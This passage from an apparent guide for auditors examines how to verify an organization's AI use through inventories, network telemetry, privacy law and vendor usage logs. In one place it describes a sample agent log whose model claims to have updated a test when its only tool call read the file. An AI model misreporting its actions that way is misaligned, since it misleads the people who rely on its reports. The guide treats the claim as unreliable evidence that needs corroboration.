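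The new list included COMPAS and the Thomson Reuters software. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) notes that the corrections department had used COMPAS for at least a decade, so the rise from zero to six does not measure growth in AI use. The technology department attributed the change to a more thorough evaluation of the answers, including meetings with agencies. Differing readings of the definition are therefore a likely explanation for much of the first year's result, though the employment department's refusal to discuss its software was a choice not to disclose.

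The interviews also led six agencies to withdraw seven systems from the inventory after deciding that the systems did not meet the definition. The California Science Center, for example, had listed a product whose automated decision features it had switched off, and the Department of Finance had listed a tool for analyzing legislative bills.

All this tested the systems that agencies had reported. Another 165 agencies returned surveys with no high-risk system, and the department's published method includes no interviews with them. To test completeness, an auditor should spend much of the interview time on departments that reported nothing even though their work makes AI use likely.

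Even a complete inventory of this kind would omit a lot of the state's AI, because the law covers only systems that produce a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, for decisions about people. KPBS notes that the inventory does not mention Poppy, an AI assistant for state employees, or the California State University's contract for a version of ChatGPT, though the law may not require it to list either.

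### The Dutch count and the public register

In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organizations to list the AI systems they were using or had tried in the previous five years. All 70 replied, and together they reported 433 systems, only 5 percent of which appeared in the government's public Algorithm Register (*Focus on AI in central government*, 2024).

That percentage makes the gap look larger than it was. The full Dutch version, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), lists 120 of the 433 systems as in use, 167 as ongoing experiments, 141 as ended, and five as having unknown status. The register contained 22 of the 433, or 5 percent. If all 22 were in use, the register covered 18 percent of the systems in use, which is still low.

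Many of the missing systems did not have to be registered. In a written parliamentary answer, published in Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2025), the responsible minister, State Secretary Szabó, explained that organizations need not register experiments that have no impact on citizens or businesses, or systems whose impact is mainly indirect. Ministries had also promised to register at least their high-risk systems by the end of 2025, so in 2024 they still had time. But in August 2025 the cabinet acknowledged that progress on registration was still insufficient, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI- en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025).

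The court's own count also has limits because it relied on what organizations reported. The court followed up on blank fields but did not check whether the lists were correct or complete. The count also excluded officials' individual use of AI, such as ChatGPT on a personal account. In interviews, a few organizations were unsure whether they had systems that EU law would ban from February 2025. One worried that suppliers were adding AI to ordinary software, so an organization could acquire it unknowingly. The total of 433 is therefore useful for judging the register, but it does not establish how much AI the Dutch government used.

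Organizations also disagreed about how to classify the systems they did report. Three of them had software for comparing fingerprints, and under the EU's AI Act one classified it as minimal risk, one as limited and one as high. The court noted that they may have used the software for different purposes, which can change the legal category. It also saw an incentive to choose a lower category, because high-risk systems must meet much stricter requirements. Szabó rejected this concern, partly because regulators can punish misclassification. The threat of punishment works only if somebody checks the classifications, and an auditor can start by comparing how different departments classify the same kind of tool and asking for the reasoning where they differ.

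### Missing notices and null compliance

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools to decide whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish the results and notify applicants. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators, acting as job seekers, look for these documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5 percent) and notices from 13 (3 percent).

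These results do not show that about 95 percent of the employers were breaking the law. An employer for which the students found no audit may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law. It may also be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or withholding an unfavorable report. Some employers may have published the documents where the students did not find them, or sent the notice to applicants by email or post, which the law allows. Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for cases where an outsider finds no evidence of compliance but cannot call it non-compliance without knowing whether the law applies to the employer.

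The definition of a covered tool makes this especially difficult. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers can therefore run identical software and have different obligations. ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* quotes lawyers whose clients thought humans had enough influence over their hiring decisions and so decided against publishing audits. Some of those clients may be right, but a job seeker cannot tell which.

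An auditor inside the company has a better chance of resolving the question. The auditor can request a list of all hiring software, including tools management considers out of scope, and the written reason for each exclusion. If the stated reason is that recruiters make the real decisions, the auditor can check in a sample of applications how often a recruiter chose someone the tool had ranked low.

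In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined how the city enforced the same law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary of the audit, reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the bias audits that 32 companies published and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential violations, though the number of actual violations may be lower.

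Here the gap had more to do with how carefully people looked. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The auditors also tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75 percent of their calls never reached the department. When Wright and colleagues published in 2024, they knew of no complaints. With a system this unreliable, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers obey the law. The broker's auditor can run a similar test by submitting a trial report to the firm's channel for AI concerns and checking whether anyone receives it.

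Other audits in New York found similar uncertainty about definitions. BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State*, a vendor's summary of a 2025 audit, reports that the motor vehicles department exempted its facial recognition system from its AI policy, although state guidelines define such systems as AI. The state's office for the aging was unsure whether the policy covered an AI companion device for older people. City & State (2026) reported in August on an audit that described New York City as relying on its agencies to self-report their AI tools. A city spokesperson responded that the latest annual report documented a record number of tools. The higher count may reflect better reporting, but auditors cannot tell from it how many tools are still missing.

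### Claims of more AI use than there was

Organizations can also report AI use that did not happen. US prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases when people were doing much of the work by hand. Companies have an incentive to overstate their AI use because investors and customers may pay more for automation than for manual labor. Overstatement can also be accidental. GAO found that the IRS had deleted some inventory entries because staff had mistakenly labeled them as AI.

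To test for overstatement, an auditor starts with the claim. Suppose the broker tells its clients that the agent matches 95 percent of invoices without human help. The auditor can select 50 matches from June and ask for records showing that the agent made each one. Payroll and contractor invoices are also worth checking. If the firm paid three temporary workers to match invoices all month, management needs to explain the 95 percent figure.

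A demonstration can mislead because somebody out of sight may be doing the work. The auditor can make this harder by supplying 1,000 unfamiliar invoices without notice while the finance team is off work. If correct matches come back within a minute, hidden manual work is very unlikely. This would show what the agent can do now, but the firm may still have processed June's invoices by hand.

The wording of management's claim matters when a process is only partly automated. "AI-powered invoice matching" would be true even if a person corrected half of the agent's suggested matches. A claim the auditor can test would give a count, such as that in June 2026 the agent matched 4,100 of 5,000 invoices without anyone choosing or correcting the match.

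## Network, device and account records

The attestation about the broker's claims handlers relied on a search of *telemetry*, the records that networks, devices and account systems produce automatically. *Network Traffic as a Scalable Ethnographic Lens* (2025) studies university students' AI use through network traffic, partly because students often hide or downplay that use when asked.

But companies collect most telemetry for security or billing, so a record may prove less than an auditor wants. A record can be evidence of *contact* (a device reached an AI service), an *account*, a *payment*, or *content* (what someone sent). To show that a claims handler broke the broker's rule on client data, an auditor needs evidence of content, which is usually the hardest to get.

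### Following one prompt

According to the attestation, a claims handler pasted a client's file into a personal AI account on 12 May. Suppose the handler used Chrome on a company laptop in the office.

The laptop first sent the name of the assistant's website to a domain name (DNS) server to get the site's numerical address. If the broker runs that server and logs its queries, the log records the device, the site's name and the time. This entry is weak evidence that the laptop even contacted the site, because browsers sometimes look up the addresses of links on a page before anyone clicks them. Laptops also store addresses for a while, so a second visit may not produce a second entry.

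Chrome then opened a connection encrypted with TLS, the standard protection for web traffic. The first message of a TLS connection normally includes the server's name in readable form, in a field called the Server Name Indication (SNI). A firewall can record that name, the time and the amount of data sent in each direction, but not the account or the text.

Many companies also send web traffic through a proxy or *gateway*, which can link a connection to a person. *Unmasking the Unseen*, by Kagan and Steinberger, describes a gateway sold by their employer, Cloudflare, that logs the user, device, location and amount of data for each interaction. The article is good evidence of what such a product can record, but weaker evidence of how many AI services it recognizes.

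A gateway can read content only if it decrypts the traffic. To do this, it ends the laptop's encrypted connection, reads the data, and opens a second connection to the website. This works because the company has installed its own certificate on the laptop. Companies often configure the gateway to search for patterns, such as policy numbers, and to store only the matches. If the handler pasted a description of a client's injury without the policy number, there might be no match. Decryption is optional on Cloudflare's gateway but necessary for its report on unapproved software, so an auditor should ask whether decryption was on throughout the period and which websites were exempt.

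A laptop's software inventory will not list an assistant used in a browser, but its browser history should contain the page and the time of the visit. Chrome normally deletes that history after 90 days, and users can clear it sooner.

The handler could also have used a browser extension without opening an assistant's website. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025), an audit of the ten most-installed AI search assistants for Chrome, notes that people can use these extensions on any web page. That would include a client's record in web-based claims software. A list of installed extensions and their permissions shows which ones could read such a page, but not whether any did.

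When the IT manager searched the network records on 6 July, those from 12 May were already gone. The browser history would have survived until about 10 August. An auditor who asked for it in July could have checked the handler's story and tested whether a search of browser histories would find a known case.

### Accounts, keys and payments

The handler signed in with a private email address and paid nothing, so the broker's account and payment records contain no trace of the incident. The finance team's invoice agent is more likely to appear in those records, because it needs credentials and somebody has to pay for it. If it runs on a rented cloud server, though, its traffic may never cross the office network.

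With *single sign-on*, employees use one company login for many services, and the identity system logs each sign-in. The log is good evidence that a company account reached a particular service at a particular time. It omits services the company has not connected and accounts that staff opened with a separate password.

Employees can also use their company login to give an outside app permission to read their email, calendar or files. The identity system usually lists the app, the person who agreed, the date and the data the app may reach. Auditors can use this list to find access that employees have forgotten, such as an AI note-taker that can still read a mailbox months after a single click. A permission proves only that the app could read the data, so the auditor needs the mail or file system's access log to show that it did.

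Programs usually identify themselves to an AI service with an *API key*, a long secret string sent with every request. The administration page for the company's account with that service may show who created each key, the creation date, and when a program last used it. If three programs share a key, the auditor cannot tell from the key alone which of them made a request. Employees can also create keys under personal accounts, which the company's page won't list, so an auditor should search the company's code and its stores of passwords and keys.

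Card statements, invoices and expense claims prove that someone paid for an AI tool, but not that anyone used it. They miss free accounts and subscriptions that employees pay for themselves, and an app store purchase may appear only under the store's name. However, finance records often go back years, so they may be the only evidence left from a period whose network logs the company has deleted.

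| Record | What it can prove | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Domain lookups | A device asked for a service's address | Export from the company's DNS server |
| Server names in encrypted connections | Contact | Export from the firewall or network monitor |
| Gateway log | Contact, usually linked to a user | Read-only account on the gateway |
| Decrypted traffic | Content, and sometimes the account | Inspection settings and stored matches, after legal review |
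| Software inventory and browser history | An installed program, or a visit to a page | Device-management console, and sometimes the laptop itself |
| Browser extensions | An installed extension and what it may read | Browser-management console |
| Single sign-on log | A company account and its sign-ins | Read-only account on the identity system |
| Permissions granted to outside apps | A link between an account and an app | Read-only account on the identity system |
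| API keys | An account that programs can use | Vendor's administration page, password stores and code |
| Card and expense records | Payment | Ledger, card statements and receipts |

### From raw export to a reliable list

An auditor should begin with the raw export, because a dashboard may show only the ten most popular apps or leave out anything the vendor has not classified. The export should include its time zone and any filters applied. It should also separate permitted connections from blocked ones, since a blocked connection is a device's failed attempt to reach a service.

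Some network monitors record only a sample of *packets*, the small units in which data travel. If a monitor keeps one packet in 1,000 at random, a brief exchange of 50 packets has a 95 percent chance (0.999^50) of leaving no record. Longer use is much easier to detect. Montieri, Nascita and Pescapè (2025), in *From Prompts to Packets*, recorded 60 hours of traffic from the ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini apps on two Android phones. Their figures imply about 4,700 packets for a 15-minute text session with Copilot. The same monitor would have about a 1 percent chance of missing that session entirely.

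Next, the auditor finds out which offices, devices and dates the export covers. Suppose the broker's equipment register lists 430 laptops, but only 391 of them appear in the gateway log for June. The auditor asks about the other 39 and learns that 12 were in storage and 27 belong to a branch office whose internet connection bypasses the gateway. The auditor therefore can't draw any conclusion about that branch from this log. The auditor can also count the entries for each hour and ask about any gaps during working hours. Test sessions run from every office and from a laptop at home can show whether the log records activity from each location.

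After that, the auditor matches the export to a list of AI services. The list needs a date because the market changes quickly. *Peeling Back the Layers* (Kitsul, 2026) found that Claude rose from the 73rd to the 20th largest service by outbound traffic on Princeton University's campus network in nine months. Kentik, a network-monitoring vendor, reports that Claude's traffic roughly tripled between late January and late April 2026, a figure best read as describing its own customers' networks. A less famous assistant can spread through a claims team just as fast, and an auditor is more likely to leave it off the list. Running an updated list against the old logs is also useful, because a gateway may have recorded a new service as "uncategorized" until the gateway's vendor added a label.

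The list should include every domain that each service uses. Montieri and colleagues found that 76 percent of connections in text sessions with the ChatGPT app went to android.chat.openai.com. A search for domains ending in chatgpt.com would have caught only about 7 percent of them. Vendors change their domains, so the auditor should check the list by using each service on a test device and recording the domains it contacts.

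### Separating deliberate use from background traffic

Some matches will not come from a person using AI. For *GenAI's impact on network data traffic today* (2025), Ericsson, which makes mobile network equipment, analyzed a week of traffic from April 2025 on one provider's network. Gemini, which comes pre-installed on Android phones, had the most users of the 21 AI apps studied, with 21 percent of all subscribers, but they averaged only about 2 megabytes (MB) a month.

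In laboratory measurements by Montieri and colleagues, ten hours of text sessions with Gemini produced 67 MB of traffic, or about 1.7 MB every 15 minutes. The average Gemini "user" in Ericsson's data transferred about that much in a month. The two studies may have counted traffic differently, but the comparison suggests that many of those subscribers barely used the app. An auditor who counted every company phone that contacted Gemini could badly overstate its use.

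Deliberate use also generates background traffic. Kitsul found traffic from startup, usage reporting and checks for automated visitors around each exchange with ChatGPT. In text sessions with Copilot, Montieri and colleagues found that only 14 percent of connections went to copilot.microsoft.com, although these carried 74 percent of the packets. Other connections went to domain names that other Microsoft products also use, such as graph.microsoft.com. If the auditor's list includes those shared names, many employees who use only the other products may appear to be using Copilot.

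The number of network connections is a poor measure of the number of prompts. In *MINT*, Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 10,000 sessions from three AI providers. A prompt sent directly to the provider by a program used one connection, but the same prompt typed into a browser used several at once. In another test, a person made a single request to a coding agent, which then sent 24 prompts over 15 minutes. An auditor who counted each prompt as an employee's decision would record 24 decisions instead of one.

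Data volume can help auditors distinguish real use from background traffic, but no single threshold will work for every service. In tests by Montieri and colleagues, ten hours of text sessions produced 1,573 MB with ChatGPT and 55 MB with Copilot. A threshold that filtered out ChatGPT's background traffic might also remove real work in Copilot.

Traffic volume is even less useful as evidence of what was sent. *Introducing Large Language Models as the Next Challenging Internet Traffic Source* (2025) measured an average of 7,593 bytes for a prompt and its answer with popular open-source models, similar to email or web browsing. Pasting in a 50,000-character claims file adds about 50 kilobytes, but a typical 15-minute ChatGPT session in the Italian tests sent more than 1 MB from the phone, so the file would not stand out. A 40 MB scan would be easier to notice, but an auditor could not tell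 from its size whether it was a work document or a personal photograph.

Low total AI traffic is weak evidence that few people use AI. On the network Ericsson studied, AI apps accounted for 0.06 percent of all traffic, even though more than a fifth of subscribers had some Gemini traffic.

To set thresholds, the auditor can leave a laptop idle for a day with an assistant open, then hold ten short conversations and compare the traffic. The results are easiest to interpret as the number of people per week, such as "nine claims handlers had at least one deliberate session with an unapproved assistant in the week of 8 June."

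The last step is to trace a sample of those sessions to people. If the log contains only a network address, the auditor needs the record of which device had that address at the time, and then the record of who was logged in to the device. Mistakes are easy because offices reuse addresses and two employees may share a computer. Once the auditor has a name, the person should have a chance to explain before anyone treats the session as a breach, since they may have opened the assistant to read its privacy terms.

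### What these records miss

Network logs miss private computers at home as well as private phones. Whether the logs cover a company laptop at home depends on the laptop's settings. Some laptops send all their traffic through the company's gateway wherever they are, while others use the gateway only for traffic to internal systems.

Home network traffic would be poor evidence of AI use for work, even if employers could examine it. Plume's *The Next Netflix Moment* reports regular AI app traffic in about 22 percent of the active homes using its equipment in April 2026. The figure covers only Plume's customers, and the traffic could come from a child's homework rather than an employee's work.

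A domain name may also be too coarse to distinguish AI use from other activity. In the tests by Montieri and colleagues, 7 percent of Gemini's connections during text sessions went to www.google.com, the address of Google's search engine. If the broker's claims software adds a button that summarizes files with AI, the button's traffic may go to the same domain the software already used. Ericsson left ordinary apps with built-in AI features out of its measurements. An auditor investigating such a feature needs the software's settings and activity log.

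An employee who signs in to the approved assistant with a personal account reaches the same website as one who uses a company account, so a search for unapproved domains will miss personal sessions. Decrypted traffic may reveal which account was in use, and some vendors let a company block personal accounts on its network. The auditor can test the block by trying to sign in with a personal account from a company laptop.

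Models that run on the laptop need no connection after they are downloaded. The network log may show the download as a file of several gigabytes from a site that hosts models, and the software inventory may list a program for running them. Using such a model still breaks the broker's policy if it forbids all unapproved assistants, but the client's data may never have left the laptop. An auditor should therefore report this use separately from use of an outside service.

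Calls from cloud servers bypass the office network too. The invoice agent might also use a model through the cloud provider's own AI service. The charge would then appear on the cloud bill, and no AI company would appear in the ledger. The auditor needs the cloud account's activity log and a bill broken down by service. Suppose the log shows that an API key was created on 14 April, the bill shows the first AI charge the next day, and the inventory has no entry for an agent. Those records would establish that the finance team had a working connection to a model, but not which invoices the agent matched.

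### Encrypted names

The server name in the TLS opening message is becoming less dependable as evidence. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, a standard published in March 2026 by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, lets a browser encrypt that name. The browser wraps the real opening message in an outer one that contains a public name, often the hosting company's. Someone watching the network can tell which hosting company the laptop contacted, but not which of its customers' websites.

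The domain lookup can still reveal the site's name, because the browser has to look up the site before connecting. To hide the name properly, the browser must encrypt the lookup too. If the broker's laptops can use only the company's own DNS server, that server's lookup log will still contain the name.

In February 2025, Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues scanned 13.4 million domains for *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello* and found that 1.1 million supported the method. Cloudflare hosted 99.99 percent of those. Whether the method hides a particular AI service from an auditor therefore depends heavily on who hosts the service.

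Between April and September 2025, about one in five Firefox users made at least one connection a day with an encrypted name. Firefox made only about 180 million such connections a day, compared with more than 60 billion in which it inserted a dummy version of the encrypted field. Browsers add the dummy so that networks cannot easily block the real one. Finding the field in a traffic recording therefore does not show an auditor that the browser hid the name.

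Both measurements predate the final standard, and use of ECH is likely to grow. Security Arsenal's *Android 17 OS-Wide ECH Rollout* (2026) reported in August that Google had announced support throughout Android 17.

Without server names, researchers can try to identify a service from its traffic pattern. Montieri and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the three apps in their study. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, was 92 percent, but it fell to 71 percent when they hid the server name, and the classifier then identified only about half of Copilot's connections. It would probably perform worse in an office, where it would have to distinguish hundreds of apps instead of three.

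A company that manages its own laptops can disable encrypted server names by policy, or intercept and decrypt the connections, as Rescorla and colleagues note. Auditors should check which of these the company did, and when. They should also match whole domains rather than exact server names, because a connection to a subdomain that serves images may identify a site whose main page is hidden. Hajda and colleagues found that in 8.9 percent of tested sites that support encrypted names, at least one request to the same domain lacked full protection.

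### Legal limits on monitoring staff

A log that links employees to websites is personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart. Both require such data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for a stated purpose. If an auditor wants to know how many employees use unapproved assistants, counting connections to named services may be proportionate, but reading everyone's prompts would be hard to justify.

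The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023 (ICO, 2023). Under the guidance, employers must have a clear purpose and a lawful basis for monitoring, and use the least intrusive means of achieving that purpose. They must tell workers about the monitoring in terms they can easily understand, and keep only relevant information. If the monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to workers' rights, employers must first carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and how to reduce them. Workers can also request the personal information collected through monitoring.

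The ICO mentions consent as a possible lawful basis, but consent is unreliable at work because an employee may not feel free to refuse.

The law firm Wiggin adds that employers should seek and document workers' views in advance, or record why they did not. Covert monitoring may be justified only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspected crime or gross misconduct. A general wish to know which AI tools people use would not normally qualify.

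These rules can make monitoring less reliable, because employees who know it is coming may switch to their phones. Existing records avoid this problem because they show what employees did before they knew about the monitoring. But the auditor must check that the company is allowed to use them for this purpose. If the broker told its staff that it kept gateway logs only to stop viruses, using those logs to identify people who broke the AI policy could be unlawful.

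In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held that Romania had failed to protect the privacy of an employee whose employer had read his private messages on a work account. The court considered whether the employer gave notice beforehand, how far the monitoring went, and whether a less intrusive method was available.

Some countries also give employees' representatives a say in workplace monitoring. In Germany, if a company has a works council (a body elected by employees), management generally needs its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor behavior or performance. The agreement may let security staff use a log but prohibit using it for discipline. An auditor should ask for any such agreement before requesting an export, because a dispute could delay the work until the log has expired.

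Personal phones deserve particular caution. Personnel Today reports that in a survey published with the UK guidance, 83 percent of respondents rated monitoring of personal devices as intrusive, and 47 percent said the same of monitoring timekeeping and access. An auditor could ask for volunteers to route their phones' traffic through a monitored connection for two weeks. Staff who use banned assistants would be the least likely to volunteer, so finding no banned use among volunteers would be weak evidence about everyone else.

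Much of an audit can proceed without names. The broker's IT department could replace each employee's name with a code and give the auditor weekly counts by team and service, while the data protection officer keeps the list matching codes to names. Teams with fewer than ten members should be combined, because "one person in the legal team" may be enough to identify somebody. If the counts show that six of the 40 claims handlers contacted an unapproved assistant in June, the auditor can report that contact. The officer would need to identify people only for the few sessions the auditor follows up.

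Counts cannot show whether any of those six pasted in a client's file. To find out, the company could search decrypted traffic for policy numbers and give the auditor only the matches, with the surrounding text removed. Kitsul was able to distinguish individual exchanges with ChatGPT in encrypted traffic by the timing, direction and bursts of the packets. An auditor with a full traffic recording might therefore estimate how many prompts a team sent without reading any of them. However, few companies keep such recordings, and the method would need testing on each assistant.

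## Usage logs and traces in finished work

Network records can show that a claims handler reached an AI assistant, but the assistant's vendor often has a record of what the handler typed. Many vendors keep a *usage log* of who used a model, when, and with what inputs, outputs or actions, and let business customers see some of it. These logs are the most direct evidence of AI use an auditor is likely to get, but they cover only the organization's own accounts. At the broker, they would cover the approved assistant and perhaps the invoice agent, but none of the dozen personal accounts.

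### What a log entry contains

Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant, publishes sample entries in its documentation. *Compliance API*, which describes how business customers export their records, includes one for a new chat. *Retrieve session transcripts* includes one for an agent that someone asked to fix software.

| What the auditor wants to know | Chat entry | Agent entry |
|---|---|---|
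| Who | Email address, user ID and internet address | User ID (a separate list gives the email address) |
| When | 10 April 2026, 08:09:10 UTC | 9 July 2026, 14:02:11 to 14:02:38 UTC |
| Which model | Absent | claude-opus-5-5 |
| Prompt | Absent, but the entry has an ID for the chat | A request to fix a failing test in a named file |
| Tool calls | Absent | One, to a tool called "Read" |
| Files touched | Absent | The named file, with its first line |
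| Approval | Absent | Absent |

A chat's entry in the usage log proves little more than that someone opened a chat from a particular account. To read the conversation, the auditor has to request it separately, using the chat's ID.

The agent entry has more detail, but it ends with the model's statement that it has updated the test, although its only tool call was to read the file. In a real log, unlike this sample, the auditor would need to find the edit, for instance in the file's version history. A tool call is evidence of what an agent tried to do, and the tool's result is evidence of what the tool returned. The agent's own summary is closer to an employee's answer in an interview and needs the same corroboration. Anthropic notes that even a full transcript covers only the exchange with Claude, "not what occurred on the device".

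Neither sample has a field for approval. If the broker's policy requires a manager to approve each payment, the auditor has to look for that approval in the payment software or an email and check that it came before the agent's tool call. A click on "allow" by the person who started the agent shows only that this person agreed.

### What metadata can answer

*Metadata* is everything in a log except the text of the conversation. It can show how many claims handlers used the approved assistant in June, when they used it, and sometimes which model they used.

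Logs can also show some of what an AI assistant did with an organization's data. Microsoft records which files and emails its Copilot assistant opened to answer a prompt, whether Copilot read or changed them, and any sensitivity label they carried. If the broker labels its client files, an auditor could count how often Copilot opened one without reading any conversations. Google spreads similar information over several logs. Google (2024) added an event to the Google Drive log for each file that its Gemini assistant reads for a user, and Google (2025) announced a similar event for Gmail messages. An auditor who exports only the Gemini log would miss both types of event.

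Metadata is much less useful when someone pastes text. A handler who copies a client's medical history from the claims software into a prompt leaves no file name in the metadata. To find out what the prompt contained, the auditor needs its text, and the law on monitoring staff may limit who can read it.

Content records also have gaps. In transcripts of sessions on a user's computer, Anthropic replaces images and PDFs with a short placeholder, so a scanned claim form would not appear. By default, it also limits each text result from a tool to 10,000 bytes. If an agent read a 50,000-character claims file, the transcript would contain about a fifth of it unless the auditor asked for more.

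Vendors' documentation is sometimes inconsistent about what a log contains. One Microsoft training page lists prompts among the contents of Copilot's audit log, but according to other Microsoft guidance, the log does not record the text of prompts or responses. The published list of fields supports the second description, because it includes only an ID for each message. Auditors can settle such a question most quickly by looking at a real log entry.

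Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events* describes an "inactive" category for events in which the user is not actively engaging with Gemini. An auditor counting users should exclude these events. After an administrator renames a user, searches no longer return events under the old name, according to the same page.

### How long the records last

Vendors differ greatly in how long they keep these records. OpenAI's *Governance* gives a 30-day limit for logs from its coding agent, Codex, while Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* gives six years for its activity feed, which contains entries like the sample chat entry above.

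| Record | Includes prompts and answers? | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: conversation logs for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Yes | 30 days |
| OpenAI: Codex, used through a ChatGPT login | Yes | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic: activity feed | No | 6 years |
| Anthropic: Claude chats | Yes | As the customer decides, unless a user deletes them sooner |
| Anthropic: agent sessions on users' computers | Yes | 6 years, unless the customer sets another period |
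| Microsoft: Microsoft 365 Copilot audit log | No | 180 days by default |
| Google: Workspace log events | No, for Gemini | Generally 6 months |
| Google: Gemini app conversations | Yes | Up to 36 months, as the customer decides |

Suppose the broker's auditor arrives on 10 July 2026 to examine January to June. With default settings, Copilot's audit log would go back to 11 January, which covers nearly the whole period, but Codex's would go back only to 10 June. The broker may have exported older records to its own archive, so the auditor should ask before concluding they are gone.

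The text of a conversation may be stored separately from the log. Microsoft lets customers set retention policies for Copilot prompts and responses separately from the audit log. In June 2026, Google (2026) added litigation holds for the Gemini app, which preserve conversations even if the user deletes them. An auditor could ask for such a hold in the first week, though it would not cover Gemini features inside other programs, such as "Help me write" in Gmail.

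Gemini Notebook, a Google tool for working with a collection of documents, is a harder case. Google's retention table states that the tool's prompts and responses disappear when the session ends, but a September announcement (Google, 2026) lists chat histories among the stored data. The announcement also introduced audit logs for the tool from 3 September, so the logs probably don't cover January to June.

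### Logging that is off, and use that it misses

Some logs are empty because nobody turned them on. Anthropic starts recording a customer's activity only when the customer enables its Compliance API, and Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* states that it does not fill in earlier activity. OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* states that the account owner must enable the audit log for programs that call OpenAI's models directly. Microsoft can also log the use of other companies' AI apps, but only for customers who turn on a service that charges by the record. The auditor therefore needs to know when the organization enabled each log and whether it is on today.

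Whether a vendor logs a session can also depend on how the user signed in. If a developer uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a laptop through the company's enterprise account, the session appears in the company's transcripts. The transcripts omit sessions that use an API key, reach the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, or run on Claude Code's own cloud service. OpenAI's export for Codex also omits use through API keys.

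This matters for the broker's invoice agent, which probably signs in with an API key. If the agent uses an OpenAI model, the audit log would record the key's creation but not what the agent sent. OpenAI may hold the prompts for up to 30 days in its abuse-detection logs, but it keeps those to enforce its own policies, not as an audit record for customers, so the broker would have to keep its own log of what the agent did.

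Log coverage also changes over time. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes adding two agent products as closing a gap. A low count of agent sessions from before such a change may mean only that the vendor was not yet collecting them.

### Testing completeness with known actions

Auditors can best find out what a log misses by performing an action and checking whether the log recorded it. In July 2025, while testing a feature that relied on Microsoft's audit log, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot could read and summarize a file without leaving the expected entry. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that this could happen by chance, and that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had disclosed the problem a year earlier. Microsoft rated the flaw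 "important", told Korman that a full fix would arrive on 17 August, and said it had no plans to notify customers.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) described an independent test after the fix in which the audit record listed the files Copilot had consulted. This is good evidence that the fix worked in the case tested, but the fix cannot restore missing entries. Korman argued that most customers' logs were probably wrong, which is plausible given how easily the problem arose, but did not measure how often it occurred. An auditor should not use Copilot records from before 18 August 2025 to show that nobody opened a particular file through Copilot.

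Even when Copilot's logging works, Copilot reading a file creates a different type of log entry than a person opening one. An auditor who searches only for ordinary file access will miss what Copilot read.

A log can also stop working after a successful repair. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), by the monitoring company Datadog, describes a test in August 2025 in which its researchers created an agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, and changed its settings. Four kinds of change that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged left no entry, even after 24 hours. They included changes to who could use the agent and whether it kept detailed logs. All four appeared when Datadog retested in October, but two were missing again in November. Logging of those two was still unreliable in March 2026, although Microsoft's engineers could not reproduce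 the fault.

The broker's auditor can run a similar test in a morning. Using a test account, the auditor holds a chat, uploads a document, asks for a summary of a stored file, deletes a conversation and has an agent read a known file, noting the time of each action. The test should cover every way staff reach the assistant, such as a browser, a phone and a button inside another program. After waiting at least a day, the auditor searches the logs for each action and checks the details of each entry. An entry that records a summary but not its source file would fail. The auditor should repeat the test later in the audit, because Datadog's October test would have been reassuring on its own.

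An export can omit entries that are in the log. Google limits exports from its standard audit tool to 100,000 rows. If 388 employees at the broker each held two sessions a week for 26 weeks, and each session generated five events, the export would need 100,880 rows. A file with exactly 100,000 rows is therefore suspicious. Anthropic's export has no total count or checksum (a code for detecting missing or altered data), and some entries become searchable late. Anthropic recommends requesting overlapping time periods and removing the duplicates.

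### Matching the log to the bill

An invoice can reveal AI use that nobody mentioned, including use through routes the auditor didn't think to test with known actions. Vendors usually charge for use by programs per *token*, a piece of text a few characters long. Suppose the broker's invoice for June shows 62 million tokens, but the invoice agent's log accounts for only 41 million, so about a third of the use is missing from the log. The agent may have repeated failed requests without logging them, or a second program may be using the same account. Breaking down the bill by API key could help show which happened.

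The totals will rarely match exactly. The vendor may close its month in a different time zone, or charge less for text that it has processed before. Before seeing the figures, the auditor should decide how large a difference needs an explanation, because almost any gap looks tolerable afterwards.

Checking AI use against billing records works badly for assistants sold by the seat, because the bill is the same whether an employee uses the assistant once or a thousand times. It also misses use billed to another account. For agent sessions on Claude, the auditor would need a separate usage report, because the transcripts do not contain token counts or costs.

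### Testing whether someone changed the log

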